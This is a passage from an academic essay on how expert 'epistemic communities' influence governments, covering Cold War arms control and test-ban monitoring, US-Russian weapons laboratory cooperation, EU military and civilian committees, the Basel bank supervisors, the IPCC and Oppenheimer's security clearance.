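The two kinds of selection make each other worse. If governments pick advisers who agree with them and scholars pick cases in which policy changed, many experts would look influential in published studies even if none of them had ever changed an official's mind.

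### How to separate persuasion from selection

Haas's proposal to compare countries with and without active experts is a good start, but a researcher also has to ask why the experts were active in one country and not the other. The most useful cases are those in which the reason had nothing to do with the experts' views. Some posts change hands because a term ends, an official retires or a seat rotates, as seats did on the European Community committee that worked out a common position on ozone. A study built on such cases could proceed in four steps:

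1. List the proposals that expert groups made to governments on a set of issues over a long period, including the ones that governments ignored.
2. Use minutes, memoranda and votes to establish what the responsible officials wanted before they dealt with the experts.
3. Find out how each adviser got the post, and separate those whom ministers picked from those who arrived through rotation or for another unrelated reason.
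4. Compare later changes in policy with changes in similar ministries where no new adviser arrived.

Persuasion would better explain why policy follows expert advice if officials moved toward the views of advisers they had not chosen. If policy changed only where ministers had picked the advisers themselves, it would be more likely that they had picked people who already agreed with them. Evidence on whether officials kept to the new policy after the adviser left would also help distinguish the two explanations.

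Such a study would be limited because archives often record what officials said in meetings but not what they believed. Governments may also leave a post to rotation because they care little about it, in which case the experts would look more influential than they are on issues that matter more to ministers.

Some existing comparisons meet part of this standard. Haas cites studies of how regulators handled the pesticides aldrin and dieldrin in the United States and Britain, and alachlor in the United States and Canada. He treats them as examples of governments reacting differently to the same expert evidence, so something other than the science must explain the difference. Dunlop mentions a similar study by Harrison of dioxins from paper mills, in which experts contributed to the differences between countries. Cross compares groups of European officials by how cohesive they are. These comparisons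 show that the same knowledge can have different effects, but because none of them depends on advisers who arrived by chance, they don't show whether the officials had been persuaded.

South African policy on AIDS shows especially clearly how hard it is to tell whether experts influenced a government. According to Dunlop, Jeremy Youde identified an epistemic community and a rival "counter-epistemic community" there, which explained the disease in fundamentally different ways and made radically different recommendations. When a government can choose between two such groups, whichever one it follows will appear to have been influential. To tell whether it was, a researcher would need to know what the country's leaders believed about AIDS before they heard from either group.

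## Arms control experts on opposing sides of the Cold War

Nuclear arms control is a hard test for the theory of epistemic communities because the American and Soviet governments kept much of the relevant knowledge secret, and because it concerned national security, where Krebs doubted that experts change leaders' minds. The Soviet experts worked for the state, as did many of the Americans, directly or under contract.

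In *The emergence of cooperation*, part of the 1992 special issue, Adler (1992) argued that the theory of arms control nevertheless spread from the United States to the Soviet Union. An American epistemic community developed the theory, and the US government adopted it as a basis for negotiation. The theory then shaped the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited defenses against nuclear missiles.

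### Why a missile defense can make both sides less safe

Arms control theory starts from deterrence, the idea that a government will not attack if it expects heavy retaliation. The retaliation it can expect depends on how many of its enemy's weapons would survive a first strike. In the 1950s Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematician at the research organization RAND, which worked mainly for the US Air Force, studied how easily a surprise attack could destroy American bombers and missiles on the ground. Vulnerable weapons endanger both sides, because in a crisis their owner may use them early for fear of losing them.

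Defending cities against missiles creates a similar danger. Suppose two states have 1,000 missiles each, and a surprise attack by either would destroy 900 of the other's, leaving 100 for retaliation. A defense that can stop 100 missiles makes little difference to a full attack by 1,000, but it would stop the entire retaliation, so it mainly benefits whoever strikes first. A government that sees its rival building such a defense will want more missiles to get through it, or will plan to fire sooner. The rival then needs a bigger defense. Both spend more, and both have more reason to attack early in a crisis.

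By the same logic, each government has an interest in the survival of its enemy's weapons. Most senior American officers found this odd, according to the historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Adler quotes. The idea seemed to imply that the United States should perhaps not aim at Soviet missiles or defend its own cities.

Adler points out that leaders had no nuclear war to learn from, so their expectations about one depended on experts' causal theories and abstract models. Unlike atmospheric chemists, who could measure ozone, the arms control community tested its ideas mostly through logic and calculation. These methods can show that a model's conclusions follow from its assumptions, but not that Soviet leaders would behave as it assumed.

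### How the theory became American policy

The American community included economists such as Thomas Schelling, who used game theory, and physicists who had worked in wartime laboratories. Adler describes it as several factions with some common ground against rivals such as the strategists who thought a country could win a nuclear war. Some of the scientists ultimately wanted disarmament and supported arms control as a temporary measure. The members therefore shared a near-term policy aim but not a long-term one, which suggests that a community can be effective with less agreement than Haas's definition implies.

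Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came to his views through government work. He was staff director of the Gaither study, a review of American defenses that ended in 1957. Its conclusions convinced him that no defense could prevent enormous loss of life in a major nuclear war as long as the Soviet Union tried to match American efforts. Wiesner then joined President Eisenhower's science advisory committee. Experience in a wartime laboratory or a military study group helped qualify people for such posts, so the government took advice largely from people it had already employed.

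In 1960 a special issue of the journal *Daedalus* brought the theory to a wider public. Its enlarged edition of 20,000 copies sold out and went into a second printing. Under President Kennedy, Wiesner became science adviser and Congress created an Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which gave the community a lasting place in government. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, came to see the arms race as a cycle of action and reaction.

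Even so, the experts did not control policy. In 1967 the Johnson administration decided to build Sentinel, a light missile defense with 17 planned sites. President Nixon replaced it in 1969 with Safeguard, which used the same components mainly to protect missile silos. This was closer to the theory, because protecting the weapons that would retaliate makes a first strike less attractive. Most scientists who spoke publicly still opposed Safeguard. Herman Kahn, who supported missile defense, estimated that about 90% of them did and complained that the debate had been one-sided. Safeguard nevertheless survived a tied Senate vote.

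### How the idea reached Soviet officials

American experts put their case to Soviet colleagues in unofficial dialogue. The best-known channel was the Pugwash conferences, which began in Pugwash, Canada, in 1957. Scientists attend them as private individuals. At the 1964 conference in Udaipur, India, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defense and the arms race. A smaller Soviet-American group, named after the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty, met for ten years from 1965. Soviet specialists could also read the American debate, since much of it was public.

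Soviet scientists were much less free to attend as individuals. In *The paradox of state strength*, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista (1995) uses Communist Party records to trace one invitation. On January 5, 1960, Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who helped run Pugwash, wrote to a Soviet colleague to propose a meeting in Geneva on technical disagreements in the official nuclear test ban talks. Three weeks later, the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and E. K. Fedorov, a geophysicist, asked the party's Central Committee to approve a delegation. The party Secretariat took up the request on February 23, seven weeks after Rotblat's letter.

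This control limited what Soviet scientists could say, but it also connected them to people in power. Officials who had approved a trip would probably want to know what the delegation had heard. An American professor could attend without asking anyone, but the US government might have no particular interest in the meeting. Researchers are still learning much about the Soviet side. In a discussion of the history of Pugwash on ISSF, an online forum for security scholars, Evangelista wrote that newer research gives a much richer account than he had been able to.

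Soviet leaders were slow to accept the American argument against missile defenses. In the early 1960s, analysts at RAND saw no sign that Soviet military planners were interested in it. In November 1964 the Soviet Union paraded what appeared to be a missile defense system, which became known in the West as Galosh. At a summit in 1967, McNamara explained the dangers of such systems to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who rejected the argument. Five years later the two governments signed the ABM Treaty, which allowed each country two defended sites with up to 100 interceptors per site.

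### Other reasons for the treaty

Adler lists several reasons Soviet leaders had to sign that had nothing to do with American theory. They thought the Americans had a strong lead in technology. They wanted recognition as an equal power and better relations with the West, and they hoped to spend the savings on the civilian economy. Missiles with several warheads, each able to hit a separate target, were also changing the strategic balance.

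The American lead is the most serious problem for Adler's argument. A government that expects to lose a missile defense race should want to stop it, whether or not it believes defenses are dangerous. The timing fits this explanation. Kosygin argued for missile defenses when the Soviet Union was building one and the United States was not, and his government accepted limits after the Americans had begun to build their own.

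Some evidence suggests that Soviet thinking had started to change earlier. Christopher Bluth, whom Adler cites, found a flurry of Soviet articles on possible changes in military doctrine from 1964 and 1965, before the United States decided to deploy. But these articles do not show that American experts had prompted the change, and the Soviet Union kept its defense of Moscow under the treaty.

Adler's case is stronger for the American side. The experts gave the US government a reason to propose limits on missile defenses when most officers thought defending the country was plainly good. Without that proposal, the Soviet motives Adler lists could have led to a different agreement, perhaps one that covered only offensive missiles.

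The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Russian leaders still count the withdrawal among their grievances, so Moscow came to defend a limit on missile defenses that Kosygin had dismissed. Moscow may have accepted the theory behind the limit, or it may only have still expected to lose a race to build such defenses.

### How experts reach a centralized state

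In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Evangelista studied contacts between Soviet and Western experts from Khrushchev's time to Yeltsin's. He argued that experts have trouble reaching the leaders of a centralized state, but that the state carries out their advice once they have persuaded its leaders. Few people made decisions in Moscow, and most scientists had no access to them. Scientists with access had to convince only those few, and no parliament or press could then block the policy. American experts could easily testify and publish, but their opponents could too.

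Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist and vice president of the Soviet Academy, advised Mikhail Gorbachev. After President Reagan announced a new missile defense program in March 1983, American scientists visited Moscow to discuss it with Velikhov and his colleagues. Evangelista concluded that a transnational community of disarmament supporters had considerable success in influencing Soviet policy on missile defense and nuclear testing in the 1980s. Soviet officials were still talking about a military answer to the American program in March 1985, so the eventual Soviet response was not inevitable.

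In July 1985 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop nuclear tests without waiting for the United States. In *The End of the Cold War*, a review of Evangelista's book, Abrams (2001) credits the decision partly to the scientists and physicians who had pressed for it, and doubts that the Soviet defense and foreign ministries came up with the idea. Abrams was not neutral, having helped found International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, one of the groups the book discusses.

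Evangelista's best evidence is that after 1989, as Soviet politics opened up, experts became freer to promote their policies but less effective at getting them carried out. If their influence had depended on the quality of their advice or the number of their contacts, it should have grown. However, the Soviet government was also collapsing, so it could carry out few policies of any kind.

Jeffrey Checkel agreed that the structure of the state affects whether ideas take hold, but looked for their source inside the Soviet Union. He traced Gorbachev's "new thinking" on foreign policy to IMEMO, a state research institute in Moscow with links to two of Gorbachev's advisers, Alexander Yakovlev and Yevgeny Primakov. Many of the ideas existed there in an early form in the 1960s, but Soviet institutions kept them from the leadership until the 1980s, when the country faced a deeper crisis in its foreign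 policy.

If suitable ideas had been available in the Soviet Union for twenty years, a lack of foreign contact cannot explain why policy had not changed earlier. Checkel therefore better explains why the general direction of policy changed when it did. His account is less helpful on specific measures, such as letting foreigners place instruments near a secret test site. That proposal came from talks between physicists and would not have followed from an institute's general outlook on world politics.

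Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) argue that scholars have paid too little attention to the Soviet economy. They count dozens of complex models of how ideas influenced Soviet policy but only a few basic accounts of economic pressure. A government that could not afford the arms race had good reason to seek a way out, whatever its scientists thought. But the same pressure could have led it to cut spending quietly without opening its test sites, so economic decline does not explain every choice.

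### Four episodes of technical cooperation

Seismologists and weapons engineers dealt with narrower questions than deterrence theorists did, and they could often test their answers. Their work falls into four episodes. The table splits the third in two because different people carried out the private project of 1986 and the official experiment of 1988.

| Episode | Who employed the experts | What they could share | What they agreed | What governments did |
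|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Conference of Experts, 1958 | Soviet state bodies; Western universities, companies and government laboratories | Methods of detecting tests and some past records | A worldwide network of control posts | Opened talks on a test ban, then disagreed about the findings |
| Group of Scientific Experts, from 1976 | Mostly government or publicly funded institutes | Seismic data, on terms their governments set | Common methods for exchanging and analyzing data | Built on the work in the 1996 test ban treaty |
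| Private monitoring project, 1986 | American universities and a campaign group; the Soviet Academy | Recordings made near test sites, but not of Soviet tests | Joint stations in both countries | Moscow gave access; Washington went on testing |
| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | Weapons laboratories and ministries | Measurements of one explosion in each country | How to measure the size of a test | Ratified an existing treaty in 1990 |
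| Laboratory cooperation, from 1992 | Weapons laboratories | Unclassified science, safety and security | Joint experiments and better protection of nuclear material | Supported the work, then stopped authorizing it |

#### Geneva, 1958

Scientists from four Western and four Eastern countries met in Geneva for seven weeks in the summer of 1958 to work out how to detect violations of a ban on nuclear tests. James Fisk of Bell Telephone Laboratories led the Americans. Fedorov, who later helped ask the party for permission to attend Pugwash, led the Soviet delegation, which also included a senior diplomat. The experts proposed about 170 control posts on land and ten on ships, and inspections of suspicious events. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to negotiate a ban.

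For underground tests, the experts had relied on records from a single American explosion. More American underground tests that autumn suggested that small explosions would be harder to tell apart from earthquakes than the experts had estimated. Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, then calculated that setting off a bomb in a large enough cavity could make its signal hundreds of times weaker. His calculation became one of the main arguments against a test ban, although RAND had also contributed much to arms control theory.

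The Soviet government refused to reopen the findings of the joint scientific report. American officials saw them as an estimate that scientists should revise when new data came in, while Soviet officials saw them as part of a bargain that the Americans were trying to escape. Johan Holst, whom Adler cites, wrote that Western participants in the East-West talks of this period often expected to convince the other side by logical argument. But logical argument could not settle whether the report was open to revision after governments had begun to negotiate over it. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

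#### The Group of Scientific Experts

In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva accepted a Swedish proposal to set up a group of seismologists, who would design a system for exchanging earthquake records among many countries. Governments nominated the members, and most came from public institutes. The group could describe how a system would work but had no mandate to judge whether it would be good enough to verify a ban on nuclear tests. This restriction kept the group out of a dispute that had divided governments since 1958, and probably helped it survive the bad East-West relations of the early 1980s.

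Governments also decided how much data to release. A station can report only the time and strength of a signal, or it can send the full recording, which lets others do their own analysis. The group tested a global exchange in 1984, mostly with brief reports, and again in 1991, with many more full recordings. A third test began in 1995. Negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, drew on this work when they designed its monitoring system.

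The group had little visible influence for almost twenty years. In 1985, its experts had official status and a shared method, but there was no treaty. They had not changed any government's mind about testing, but they maintained a common standard of evidence that was ready to use when governments wanted one.

#### The private project and the official experiment

In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy to set up seismic stations near the two countries' main test sites. American university seismologists were recording in Kazakhstan by July. The Soviet Union had unilaterally paused its tests, so the seismologists recorded earthquakes and background noise. After Soviet testing resumed in 1987, they had to switch off their instruments during each test.

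The project still produced useful recordings, which showed how well the region's rock carried seismic waves. It also weakened the argument that Moscow would never accept foreign monitors on its territory. Velikhov could get access to a secret region because the Soviet leadership listened to him. His American partners could act without their government's backing but had no power to commit it or change its policy, and the Reagan administration continued testing. This fits Evangelista's contrast between the two states well.

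The official experiment two years later involved the weapons laboratories and concerned the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited tests to 150 kilotons and which neither country had ratified. The Americans suspected Soviet violations, but the size of an explosion is hard to judge from distant seismic records because some rock carries the waves better than others. The Americans preferred to lower a cable into a hole near the bomb and measure how fast the shock wave crushed it, while Soviet experts favored seismic measurement.

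In August 1988 a Soviet team measured an American explosion in Nevada, and in September an American team measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. The two sides used both methods. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, proof that the methods were accurate made it possible to ratify the treaty in 1990. Measurement could settle the dispute over the size of tests, but not the dispute over whether missile defenses make war more likely.

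#### The weapons laboratories after 1990

American and Soviet weapons scientists also met through the 1988 experiment. In 1990 Viktor Mikhailov, a leading Soviet weapons scientist, invited Americans to visit the secret cities that housed the Soviet laboratories. When the Americans arrived, their hosts had proposals for joint research ready, as Physics Today's *Doomed to Cooperate* recounts. Siegfried Hecker, the director of Los Alamos, then struggled to get permission for American weapons scientists to work with the Soviets. He won over the US energy secretary, James Watkins, in December 1991, a few weeks before the Soviet Union collapsed.

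In February 1992 the directors of the two main Russian design laboratories visited their American counterparts, who then went to Russia. Both governments had approved the exchange, according to Hecker's Stanford FSI article *Nuclear cooperation essential*. The work began with unclassified basic science. The Arms Control Association's *The Era of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation* notes that only months earlier the participants had been designing ways to destroy one another's countries. Irvin Lindemuth, who studied these joint projects, found that they created the conditions for cooperation on controlling nuclear materials.

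American and Russian weapons experts could discuss a good deal without revealing how their weapons worked. CISAC's *U.S.-Russian teamwork kept nuclear weapons safe* describes a workshop on taking weapons apart safely, held in the closed city of Sarov in 2000. A Russian engineer told the audience that nuclear weapons stink when workers open them, which both sides knew from experience. The engineers' secret work made these contacts sensitive, but it also made them worthwhile, because almost no one else could share experience of such problems.

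In the *Epilogue* to *Doomed to Cooperate*, a two-volume history from 2016, Hecker credits the cooperation with helping to prevent the disasters that Western governments had feared. Russia had no serious nuclear accident, lost very little nuclear material, and had no weapons stolen. Hecker is well placed to know what the scientists did, but he was also one of the program's founders. Russian guards and officials had their own reasons to protect the weapons, so it is hard to say how much would have gone wrong without American help.

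### Why the laboratory cooperation ended

The cooperation had been declining for about a decade before governments stopped it. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a master's thesis at American University that applies Haas's and Adler's ideas to the case, finds that a transnational epistemic community shaped how both countries first saw their interests in the chaos after the Soviet collapse. Contacts from before the end of the Cold War were one of the biggest reasons for the community's success. Its influence then weakened as bureaucratic interests deepened its existing divisions and Russian scientists lost resources.

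The two governments also wanted different things. Hecker writes that Washington was willing to keep working with Russia on the security of nuclear material but would not approve joint science and nuclear energy projects. Moscow wanted those projects and had lost interest in American help with nuclear security. Each government treated cooperation on the other's priorities as a favor. Lindemuth had already pointed out that the United States had rebuffed Russian proposals and had not kept some of its promises.

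After the Ukraine crisis began in February 2014, both governments refused to authorize meetings between their weapons scientists or to let them attend each other's conferences. In Hecker's account, the scientists still trusted one another, and recent agreements between the governments still gave the work a legal basis. Prospects had not improved by 2023, when *Working with the Adversary*, from the American research organization CNA, called the near-term outlook for nuclear cooperation with Russia and China dim.

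The thesis and Hecker's account are compatible. Lost resources and bureaucratic interests help explain why the program was already weak, and the political break explains why even the remaining meetings stopped. In both accounts, the experts continued to agree about the dangers of poorly protected nuclear material. A community can therefore keep its knowledge and friendships but still lose its role in cooperation between states if its members work for governments that can forbid them to meet.

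### Did leaders decide first?

A skeptic could say that in each case leaders already wanted an agreement before they let the experts meet, and a good deal of evidence supports this. The Soviet Union had announced a halt to its tests before the 1958 conference, and Eisenhower and Khrushchev had arranged the conference by letter. A second meeting of experts in Geneva later that year, on preventing surprise attacks, produced no agreement because the two governments did not want to discuss the same things. The 1988 experiment took place after both governments had opened talks on testing.

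Hecker notes that the United States and Russia worked closely together on the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, a year after they had ended their laboratory cooperation and stopped their weapons scientists from meeting. Bad relations did not prevent the two governments from cooperating when both wanted a result.

But the order of events does not always fit the skeptic's argument. The US government had not asked for the private project of 1986 and did not want the test ban that the project's organizers hoped for. In 1990 and 1991 the laboratories proposed cooperation first, and Hecker needed more than a year to get American approval. Watkins may have agreed because the Soviet collapse had changed American interests, as a skeptic could reply, but by then the laboratories had supplied contacts and a list of projects that officials did not have.

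The Group of Scientific Experts is the clearest exception, since it worked through long periods when the main nuclear powers were not ready to ban all tests. Leaders decided when to negotiate the 1996 treaty, but the experts' earlier work affected what they could agree on. In 1958 leaders had wanted a system quickly, and the one they received was based on evidence from one underground explosion and was in dispute within months. The system for the 1996 treaty had gone through years of trials. Even so, the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, partly because opponents doubted that anyone could verify it.

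## What changes when an expert works for the state

Most of the seismologists who prepared the monitoring system for the 1996 test ban treaty worked for public institutes. American and Russian weapons scientists also did their governments' work, and after 2014 those governments stopped them from meeting. State employment is evidently compatible with both results, but there is a plausible argument that it ends experts' part in cooperation between states:

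1. Experts can influence several governments at once because officials treat their advice as knowledge and not as one country's position.
2. A state that employs experts can decide what they say, what they publish and whom they meet.
3. The experts' advice then becomes a national position, or officials in other countries assume that it is one.
4. Experts who work for the state therefore lose their influence on other governments.

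Haas thought that government posts gave experts lasting influence but also exposed them to pressure.

### Does advice have to look neutral?

Drake and Nicolaïdis, who studied the experts behind trade in services, did not think an expert's employer mattered much. They wrote, in a passage Cross quotes, that "the issue is not where community members sit but instead what they say". But they also thought the members' authority came from beliefs about causes that looked "scientifically objective" to policymakers outside the group. An expert's beliefs will no longer look objective to a foreign minister who suspects the expert is repeating a government's instructions.

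Cross's own position has a similar tension. She argues that experts inside government keep "independent agency", but she agrees with Haas that expertise is most powerful when people believe it is free from political interference. Both claims can be true only if outsiders can tell an independent official from one who is following orders.

Experts can also influence a government from inside it, whereas the argument against state employment rests on the assumption that they do so from outside. In the Mediterranean, officials listened largely to scientists from their own country. An Egyptian minister did not have to decide whether a French chemist was neutral if an Egyptian chemist in the ministry had already compared results with French laboratories. A government post helped experts exert this kind of influence. In the ozone talks, experts helped persuade the American government, which then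 put pressure on others. European officials could respond to that pressure without thinking that American scientists were impartial.

Officials also need less faith in an expert when they can check the evidence. The joint American and Soviet measurements of 1988 helped settle a dispute about nuclear tests, even though the participants came from weapons laboratories and ministries. But nobody can safely test a prediction about how an enemy would behave in a nuclear war. The appearance of neutrality therefore matters most when experts have to persuade foreign officials directly of something those officials cannot check.

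### What an employer can control

Every state has some power over its employees, but governments differ in how much they use it. Haas cites a survey of the main Western industrialized countries in which most civil servants saw themselves as technicians, policymakers or brokers, while elected politicians saw themselves as advocates and partisans. He concluded that professionals' training and personal views also affect how far they sympathize with their agency's mission. The survey is only weak evidence that officials are independent, since those who see themselves as technicians may still give way when a minister insists.

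For *Cooperation by Committee*, Cross (2010) interviewed 28 members of two European Union committees, one military and one civilian, that advise on missions abroad. Member governments send instructions to their delegates on both committees. On the civilian committee, a telegram usually meant that the government had a fixed position. Instructions by phone or email were looser, and the delegate had usually helped to write them. One delegate received no particular instructions in two-thirds of cases. Larger countries tried to keep more control, while smaller ones did not have enough staff to follow everything in Brussels. Some delegates asked for instructions because acting without them was a personal risk.

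Governments turn to experts when they do not understand a problem, and that lack of understanding makes it hard to dictate the experts' conclusions. But an official needs no technical knowledge to refuse a travel request, classify a report or cancel a contract. We therefore expect states to control experts' contacts and publications more easily than their reasoning. The weapons scientists fit this pattern, since they still agreed about the dangers of poorly protected nuclear material after their governments had ended the meetings.

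States can also control experts they do not employ. In the Mediterranean plan, France blocked money for research that might have weakened its negotiating position, which affected scientists whether or not they worked for the state.

### Generals and ambassadors under instructions

The EU Military Committee is a good test of whether an official's advice has to become a national position. Its permanent members are mostly three-star generals and admirals, and they had served an average of 35 years when Cross interviewed them. All but two had trained outside their own country. They met formally once a week, and various members also had working dinners with diplomats three or four times a week.

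The generals distinguish between meetings with "flags up" and "flags down". When flags are up, they present their governments' positions and someone records what they say. When flags are down, they can say whether they agree with their instructions and look for a solution on professional grounds. In these informal meetings, a general who begins with "I have instructions to say" is warning colleagues that his government will not change its position, and perhaps that he personally disagrees with it. Sending a deputy to read the instructions aloud is a stronger version of the same warning.

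These habits let the generals' colleagues separate a government's view from a professional one, even when the same person expresses both, so a general can state a national position without losing credibility as an expert. But only people who are in the room and understand the signals can make this distinction. Very few of the committee's papers become public, so an outside government would usually see an agreed EU position but not the professional discussion that led to it.

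Ambassadors to the EU have even more reason to follow orders, since their governments have considerable power to punish those who disobey. According to Cross, they nevertheless try to persuade one another rather than just bargain. They promote the benefits of common action to their own governments and warn them that arguments based on national self-interest will not convince the others. Ambassadors can influence their instructions in this way because they know better than officials at home what the other countries will accept.

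The military committee can also advise against something politicians want. In late 2008 some political leaders called for an EU battle group to protect refugees in Kivu, in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo. The generals agreed that this was impractical, because 1,500 troops were too few and the area was remote, with few roads. The EU did not send the force, and Cross believes that the generals' expertise affected the outcome. But Britain and Germany were reluctant to send troops anyway, so the advice may have given them a respectable reason to refuse.

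The civilian committee was less cohesive. Many of its members were early- or mid-career diplomats with little experience of crisis management. Its hardest case was a mission to support the police and courts in Kosovo, whose independence five member states opposed. Delegates from those five had very specific instructions, so the committee adopted the planning documents before Kosovo declared independence, in language that avoided the question of its status. The delegates could work within their instructions, but they could not change their governments' views on Kosovo. Cross concludes that national interest ultimately wins if a country has a lot at stake.

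The two committees differed in more than cohesion, so comparing them doesn't establish that cohesion protected the generals' independence. The generals were near the end of their careers and probably had less to fear from displeasing their governments. They also dealt mostly with operations that governments had already approved in principle. The main evidence of their independence is their own testimony, and people tend to think well of their own judgment. The member states are also close allies. If a general from a hostile country said "I have instructions to say", the others might wonder whether his government had told him to drop that hint.

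### Central bankers and the Basel capital rules

Bank supervisors are public officials who wrote international rules themselves. According to the Bank for International Settlements' *History of the Basel Committee*, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, all rich countries, created the committee at the end of 1974, after the German bank Herstatt failed. In 1988 the committee agreed that international banks should hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, weighted for risk. Capital is mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything.

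In *Basel banking supervisors and the construction of an international standard-setter institution*, Drach (2018) used archives and biographies to study the members of the Basel committee. Of the 50 people whose biographies could be found, 24 had at least a year of international experience or had belonged to several other international groups. The members had real authority at home, but in Basel they acted as experts for the central bank governors. They were relatively independent, partly because of their technical knowledge and partly because some worked for bodies other than central banks.

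This independence was weaker on important questions. The governors briefed members at home and put considerable pressure on them over the capital rules from 1984. But the governors could not write the reports themselves, so they still depended on the supervisors. This largely fits the view that an employer who lacks knowledge has less control over content but can still set the agenda.

Kapstein (1992), in *Between power and purpose*, attributes the eventual standard for bank capital to American and British power combined with a shared purpose. He did not argue that the central bankers were an epistemic community in Haas's sense. During the debt crisis of the early 1980s, they agreed that a run on one international bank could cause a global catastrophe, but not, at first, on what to do. In January 1987, after three months of talks, the United States and Britain announced a common measure of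 capital. The Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987) presented it as a response to demands from international banks for more similar rules. Since London and New York were the main centers of international banking, other countries had good reason to join.

Kapstein's doubts do not support the argument against state employment. The central bankers seem to have fallen short of the definition because they began without a shared policy aim, which had little to do with who employed them. Legal independence from ministers does not seem to have been essential either. The Federal Reserve had it, but the Bank of England, the other leader in the talks, did not gain control of interest rates until 1997.

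But the case is not good evidence for the opposite view either. Officials can negotiate a common rule while openly representing their countries, without anyone taking them for neutral experts. National interests also affected the content of the Basel rules. Banks did not have to hold capital against loans to governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that included every state on the committee. Even *Knowledge, power and monetary bargaining*, which counts central bankers as an epistemic community, attributes the content of the Maastricht Treaty on European monetary union largely to structural factors. Even if central bankers qualify, their influence has to be established separately.

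The supervisors' strongest advantage was that many could help put the rules into effect at home. *Architects of stability*, a later review, calls their achievements "undeniable – and even unexpected". But officials who can adopt a rule may also be able to abandon it. In *Basel consensus, reforms under pressure by US banks*, Davies (2025) described supervisors as split between fear of too much regulation and fear of another financial crisis. Davies also saw the United States moving away from Basel III, a later version of the rules.

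### The climate panel

Climate scientists had more freedom before governments took over assessment. In 1985, 89 participants from 29 countries met in Villach, Austria, and concluded that government policies could profoundly affect future warming. UNEP and two other international bodies then set up an advisory group of seven experts. Participants at a 1987 workshop in Bellagio proposed a limit on the rate of warming and a 66% cut in carbon dioxide emissions. Participants at a 1988 conference in Toronto called for a 20% cut by 2005.

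*Knowledge, Power and Order in the Construction of Environmental Politics* recounts that the US Department of Energy opposed action on climate and criticized the Villach findings because government officials had not taken part. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department favored work on a treaty. This disagreement led the United States to propose an intergovernmental assessment, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) held its first session in 1988.

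Governments elect the IPCC's bureau, which selects authors from people nominated by governments and accredited organizations. The authors, most of whom work for universities or research institutes, write the chapters and respond to comments from other experts and from governments. Government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, with authors present to ensure it stays consistent with the chapters. In 2014, for example, one full report included figures comparing the emissions of different groups of countries, but delegates removed them from the summary.

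Haas regards the IPCC as an attempt by governments to regain control of the scientists and the diplomacy. One of his objections is that governments elect the chair and can keep out an effective member of the epistemic community. In 2002 Robert Watson, who had helped lead the ozone assessments, lost the chair to Rajendra Pachauri, the candidate the US government supported. But the panel's first chair, Bert Bolin, had been a key member of the community that put climate change on the agenda. The political scientist Matthew Paterson thought the IPCC showed the epistemic community "at its most organised".

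Haas and Paterson are looking at different things. The panel organized climate scientists on a scale they could hardly have managed alone, but it also restricted what they could recommend. Its reports are supposed to inform policy without prescribing it, so the scientists could not use them to call for a 20% cut in emissions, as the Toronto conference had done. In Haas's terms, they keep their causal beliefs and tests of validity but have to leave their policy aim outside the panel, though they can still argue for one as individuals.

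Line-by-line approval also makes it awkward for a government to dispute the science in later negotiations, because the government has already accepted every sentence of the summary. The process probably makes some findings both more cautious and harder to ignore. It is hard to say whether experts with more independence would have achieved more. Scientists agree on the summaries of the ozone assessments among themselves, and governments did far more about ozone than about climate change. But cutting carbon dioxide emissions costs much more, and the costs fall unevenly.

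### Oppenheimer's security clearance

The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs and later chaired the scientific advisory committee of the US Atomic Energy Commission. In October 1949 the committee advised against an all-out effort to develop the hydrogen bomb. President Truman ordered the work to go ahead in January 1950. The commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance in December 1953, and in June 1954 it voted four to one not to restore it.

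Oppenheimer was an outside adviser, not a full-time government employee. He directed the Institute for Advanced Study, a private research institute in Princeton, and kept that job after the government ended his access to secret information. Without that access, however, he could not advise the government on nuclear weapons. In this field, control of secrets gave the state as much power over an outside adviser as over its own staff.

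It is not clear that J. Robert Oppenheimer's advice caused the US Atomic Energy Commission to revoke his security clearance in 1954. The commission's majority cited his associations with communists and false statements he had made to security officers, some of which he admitted, and said it was not punishing him for his opinions. But the charges that opened the case had included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Isidor Rabi also opposed the bomb in 1949, but he kept his clearance and succeeded Oppenheimer as chair of the commission's General Advisory Committee. Unwelcome advice alone did not end an adviser's career, but it was riskier for someone with a vulnerable past. In 2022 the US energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, annulled the 1954 decision and called the process flawed.

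As part of the 1949 advice, Rabi and another member, Enrico Fermi, proposed that the United States invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop the hydrogen bomb. Their proposal was secret, so they could not find out from Soviet physicists whether it had any chance. The advisers had excellent access to their own government at the time, but no way to build agreement with their Soviet colleagues.

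### Five conditions that matter more than the employer

These cases suggest five conditions that predict experts' influence on cooperation better than the name of their employer:

| Condition | What to ask | A favorable case | An unfavorable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to decision makers | Does the advice reach someone who can act on it? | Basel supervisors | Oppenheimer after 1954 |
| Contact with foreign colleagues | Can the experts meet and write to one another regularly? | EU generals | American and Russian weapons scientists after 2014 |
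| Freedom to share findings | Can colleagues abroad see the data and the reasoning? | Authors of the IPCC's full reports | American advisers on the hydrogen bomb in 1949 |
| Freedom to disagree | Can the experts contradict their government and keep their position? | EU generals in informal meetings | EU delegates with firm instructions on Kosovo |
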